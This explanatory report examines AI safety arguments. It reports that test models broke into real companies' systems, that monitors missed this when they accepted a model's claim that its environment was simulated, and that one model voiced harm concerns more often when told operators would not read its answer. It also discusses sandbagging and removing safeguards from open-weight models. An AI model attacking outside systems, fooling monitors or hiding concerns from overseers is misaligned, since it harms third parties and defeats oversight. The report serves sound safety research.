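Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic came across it in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, in a set of tests with internet access that the search had overlooked.

In February Anthropic argued that sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and in March METR reviewed the argument. Neither organisation knew that an early version of the model had attacked real systems weeks before, so both judged the model on a record that lacked one of the worst incidents. The conclusion may still have been right, since nobody has found that the model had hidden goals, and Anthropic's first impression is that this incident was no worse than the others.

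Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training runs and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The method for estimating animal populations also applies here. The first search found three incidents, the second found four, and three were in both. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or four, which leaves none undiscovered. This estimate is weaker than it looks because the two searches weren't independent, since both relied on AI to recognise misconduct. Anthropic also knew of all four cases when it designed the second search, so finding them again was a modest test. The first stage could have missed a break-in that left no obvious sign of internet access.

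Still, the wider search is good evidence that break-ins as blatant as these were rare. Anthropic's first search failed because it left out a whole set of transcripts, and checking the 141,000 it did cover more carefully could not have made up for that.

In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest of the three incidents then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Including the January case, the longest delay was about seven months.

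### Which assumptions failed

The clearest failure was in a control measure. The test environments were supposed to keep the models off the internet but didn't, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if they had. All four involved the same outside partner, an obvious coupling factor. The safeguards against hacking had also been turned off deliberately, so a single set-up mistake left little else to prevent the incidents.

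In Korbak's terms, the claim that failed was that the safeguards in use are the ones the red team attacked. Protections that a control evaluation would have relied on were missing or switched off in the models' environment, so the models didn't have to be better than a red team. A developer's red-team success rate for its ordinary deployments, even if very low, doesn't measure the risk in a test environment run by somebody else.

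Anthropic's alignment testing before release also failed, giving no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, a few runs would have revealed the problem before release if anyone had thought of the exercise. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such actions in roughly 30% of runs, though only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise.

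Detection was the third weak point. The August argument about reversible harm assumes that a model which misbehaves repeatedly will be caught, but Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and nobody noticed at the time. In later retests, Anthropic's newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

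This bears on METR's inference from its researcher's success. Mythos 5 planned in text, and a monitor given that text would still have drawn the wrong conclusion. The error did not require any intent to deceive, because the monitor also accepted an argument the model used to justify its own conduct. The model's error and the monitor's had the same cause, so the monitor's approval was not independent evidence.

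Claim 1 held up better over the summer. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between copies of a model and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. One result was a small sign to the contrary. When researchers asked Mythos 5 mid-transcript whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time if they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model plays down such worries when it writes to people. This falls far short of strong covert capability, but the August argument depends heavily on what models reveal, and Mythos 5 revealed more when told that the operators would not read its answer.

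No known red-team scenario had covered the incidents, and Anthropic hadn't anticipated them in its own tests. When METR's researcher tested the monitoring of Anthropic's agents, the researcher played a model trying to evade it, whereas these models left their work in plain view and still went unnoticed. None of the eight pathways clearly describes a model that attacks unrelated companies to finish an exam. That doesn't refute Claim 7, which concerns catastrophes, because these break-ins were far from catastrophic. But the list of pathways had much the same weakness as the official description of an attacker in nuclear security. Its writers listed the attacks they considered most important, and the first serious incidents took another form.

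Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents, and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to those incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain.

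A company that has just found serious gaps in its own evidence has good reason to raise its risk rating, even if its eight claims look as convincing as before, because it may have learned that arguments of this kind are wrong more often than it had supposed. The formula has no term for how often such arguments are wrong. But neither rating comes with a number, so an outsider can't tell whether the company now thinks the risk is twice or twenty times as high, or what further discovery would move the rating to "moderate".

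## Why the bound lapses when model weights are published

The engineering company's red team got source code out in 2% of its attempts against an agent running behind the company's safeguards, so that figure describes the agent and the safeguards together. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines. If the agent's weights leaked, or its developer published them as *open weights*, other people could run the same agent with weaker safeguards or none, and the 2% figure would not apply to their copies.

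A control argument assumes that the safeguards are always in use. Balesni and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if somebody steals or publishes the weights, or if outsiders learn enough to reproduce the system. They want security to match the interest of likely thieves, including governments. A developer who publishes the weights deliberately gives up the assumption. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI ran its model Kimi K3 behind a layer of safeguards on its own service. According to Forkast, it then released the weights for download on July 27, 2026, and users who run their own copy bypass that layer.

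The risk is still P(scheming) × P(harm given scheming), but somebody has to estimate the second factor again, over every setting in which people run the model. Suppose nine copies in ten run behind safeguards as good as the engineering company's, and a scheming agent would succeed 60% of the time without them. The average success rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

and most of it comes from the copies that no red team tested. If a thousand companies each ran one copy of a scheming agent, about 78 of them would lose code. The developer can't even check the shares in this calculation, because nobody who downloads a model has to report how they run it.

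Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer claim a red-team bound for the model in general. A company that downloads the model and puts its own safeguards around it can still red-team that combination and use the resulting bound as before.

### Arguments that depend on withdrawing a model

Publishing the weights also weakens safety arguments that don't involve control measures. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 work on safety cases, discuss a developer who argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Because of the elicitation gap, someone may later get more out of the model than the testers did. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developer can answer this either by showing a large margin between the model's ability and a dangerous level, or by watching for better elicitation and withdrawing the model if the margin gets too small. The second answer works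 only if the weights are secure, because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people hold.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer that fears novices will use its AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The developer keeps red-teaming its safeguards after launch and promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk climb towards its threshold. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then tested it by simulating the sudden discovery of a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that reacts within a month would therefore have time to repair the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access. They acknowledge that a month would be too long for harm that takes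 only days.

If the weights are published, the three months start on the day of release and the last resort is no longer available. This safety case also includes the claim that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That may be reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release.

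### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI expected people to retrain gpt-oss-120b, so before it was published in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results.

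They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. One round of training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Other rounds aimed to improve its skill in biology and hacking.

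They then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules treat a capability as seriously dangerous. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3–5 points above DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in hacking. The retrained model still scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the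 retrained model did not reach "High" in either field (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. That is the safer error when deciding about added risk. Outsiders have more trouble judging the absolute risk. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR urgently requested clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so readers can't tell how far below the thresholds the model was.

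### What the test bounds

Like a red-team result, worst-case fine-tuning gives an upper bound only if the testers are good enough. When the weights are published, the testers have to be at least as good as anyone who will ever modify the model, including people using methods not yet invented. That is a much stronger assumption than red-team competitiveness in a single company.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and no further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. METR adds a case that the study deliberately excluded, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

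An attacker with a private copy can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but an attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unobserved.

The study measured only how much harm the model could help people do, not whether it had hidden goals. A model that has learned to comply with every request could still be scheming. OpenAI also left out a third danger it tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because it thought gpt-oss was far from "High" there and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

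Sandbagging could have distorted even the measures of ability, because the study relied mostly on reinforcement learning, which is open to exploration hacking. Wallace and colleagues tried training on demonstrations only briefly, for computer hacking tasks, and saw no improvement. The model's usual mistakes, such as misusing tools and giving up too soon, look like ordinary incompetence, but a sandbagging model would have reason to make mistakes like these.

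### Open releases in 2026

The closest successor to OpenAI's study is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which accompanied Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did. This test was milder than OpenAI's because OpenAI also trained its model to become better at the dangerous tasks.

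Apollo Research, one of Thinking Machines' four outside testers, did examine scheming, evaluation awareness and sabotage. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests for loss of control. This result compares Inkling's abilities with those of other models, but it doesn't show how Inkling would use the abilities it has.

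A month later, the Chinese company Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security firms got access first. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, later published general guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release and says developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

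Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the logic of control. If a closed model is safe only because of the safeguards around it, publishing its weights must increase the risk. The lack of evidence may reflect how rarely developers have needed such safeguards to contain a model. Z.ai also has an interest in whether open release is thought to increase this risk, since it publishes its own models' weights.

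### What a developer can still argue

Without control measures, a developer might rely on alignment evidence instead. Balesni and colleagues point out that this evidence also assumes secure and unmodified weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning, with no harmful intent, eroded a model's safety training. Even excellent alignment evidence therefore covers only unmodified copies.

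The correlation problem also becomes more serious. In the ten-test example, clean results never brought the chance of scheming below about 5.3%. With a 2% bound on harm given scheming, the risk would be about 0.1%. If thousands of unguarded copies make harm nearly certain once the model is scheming, the risk is about 5%. The copies also share a cause of failure, because a hidden goal in the original weights is present in all of them. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

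Publication produces new alignment evidence, since outside researchers can examine the model's internals and repeat the developer's tests, but this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to publish. A *staged release* provides some of it earlier. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group of users, then offering monitored public access and fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and publishing the weights only if the results support it. The developer can withdraw the model at any stage before the weights are published.

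The early stages also give the rest of the world time to prepare. Better-protected computer networks, or checks by companies that make DNA to order, reduce the harm whether or not anyone controls the model. Tse and colleagues would accept a release only if society can absorb the danger it adds, so the same model might be safe to publish one year and not another. This condition is reasonable, but it is very hard to measure how much danger society can absorb. The engineering company can attack its own monitor 300 times, but nobody can test a country's hospitals that way. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects when it announced the model. Those flaws still have to be fixed, and two weeks is a short time to fix that many.

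### Relying on a margin of incapability

The remaining argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Like a control argument, it doesn't depend on the model's goals. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, provided the margin is large. A model that can't complete a simplified network attack is unlikely to manage a real one. Keeping such a model's weights private would add little safety, and would deprive researchers of a model to study and defenders of a tool to adapt.

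The margin for an open-weight model has to last much longer than the margin for a closed one. Suppose danger begins at 60 points on a test, and better elicitation adds a point a month. A developer that can withdraw a closed model within a month could accept a score of 59. An open-weight model that people will still be using in three years would have to score no more than 24 on the day of release.

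Recent models have also reduced much of the margin in hacking. In OpenAI's tests in August 2025, gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack it tried without hints. By June 2026, two security firms had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The non-profit SaferAI put it a few months behind them in hacking and biology, and it refused none of SaferAI's tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. These tests differ from OpenAI's, so they don't measure the change exactly, but a developer can no longer assume that an open-weight model will be a poor hacker.

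Developers have increasingly relied on a weaker claim, that a new model adds little to what people can already download. OpenAI used it alongside its finding on absolute ability, and Thinking Machines made it the main basis for releasing Inkling. But small increases compound. If each release is 5% more capable than the best open-weight model before it, ten releases raise the level by 63%, though no single developer has taken a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and ask developers to consider absolute risk too.

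The comparison also works better for misuse than for scheming. A criminal who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another one. But an existing model that isn't scheming doesn't reduce the danger from a new one that is. Businesses that switch from the old model to the new one would take on a new risk, even if the two had identical scores.

Showing that a model is weak in absolute terms is also becoming harder. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected clearly ruling out the next level of dangerous capability "may soon be difficult or impossible". Clymer and colleagues had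 rated the argument from inability as weak for more advanced models. They thought a model able to do half of all paid mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.
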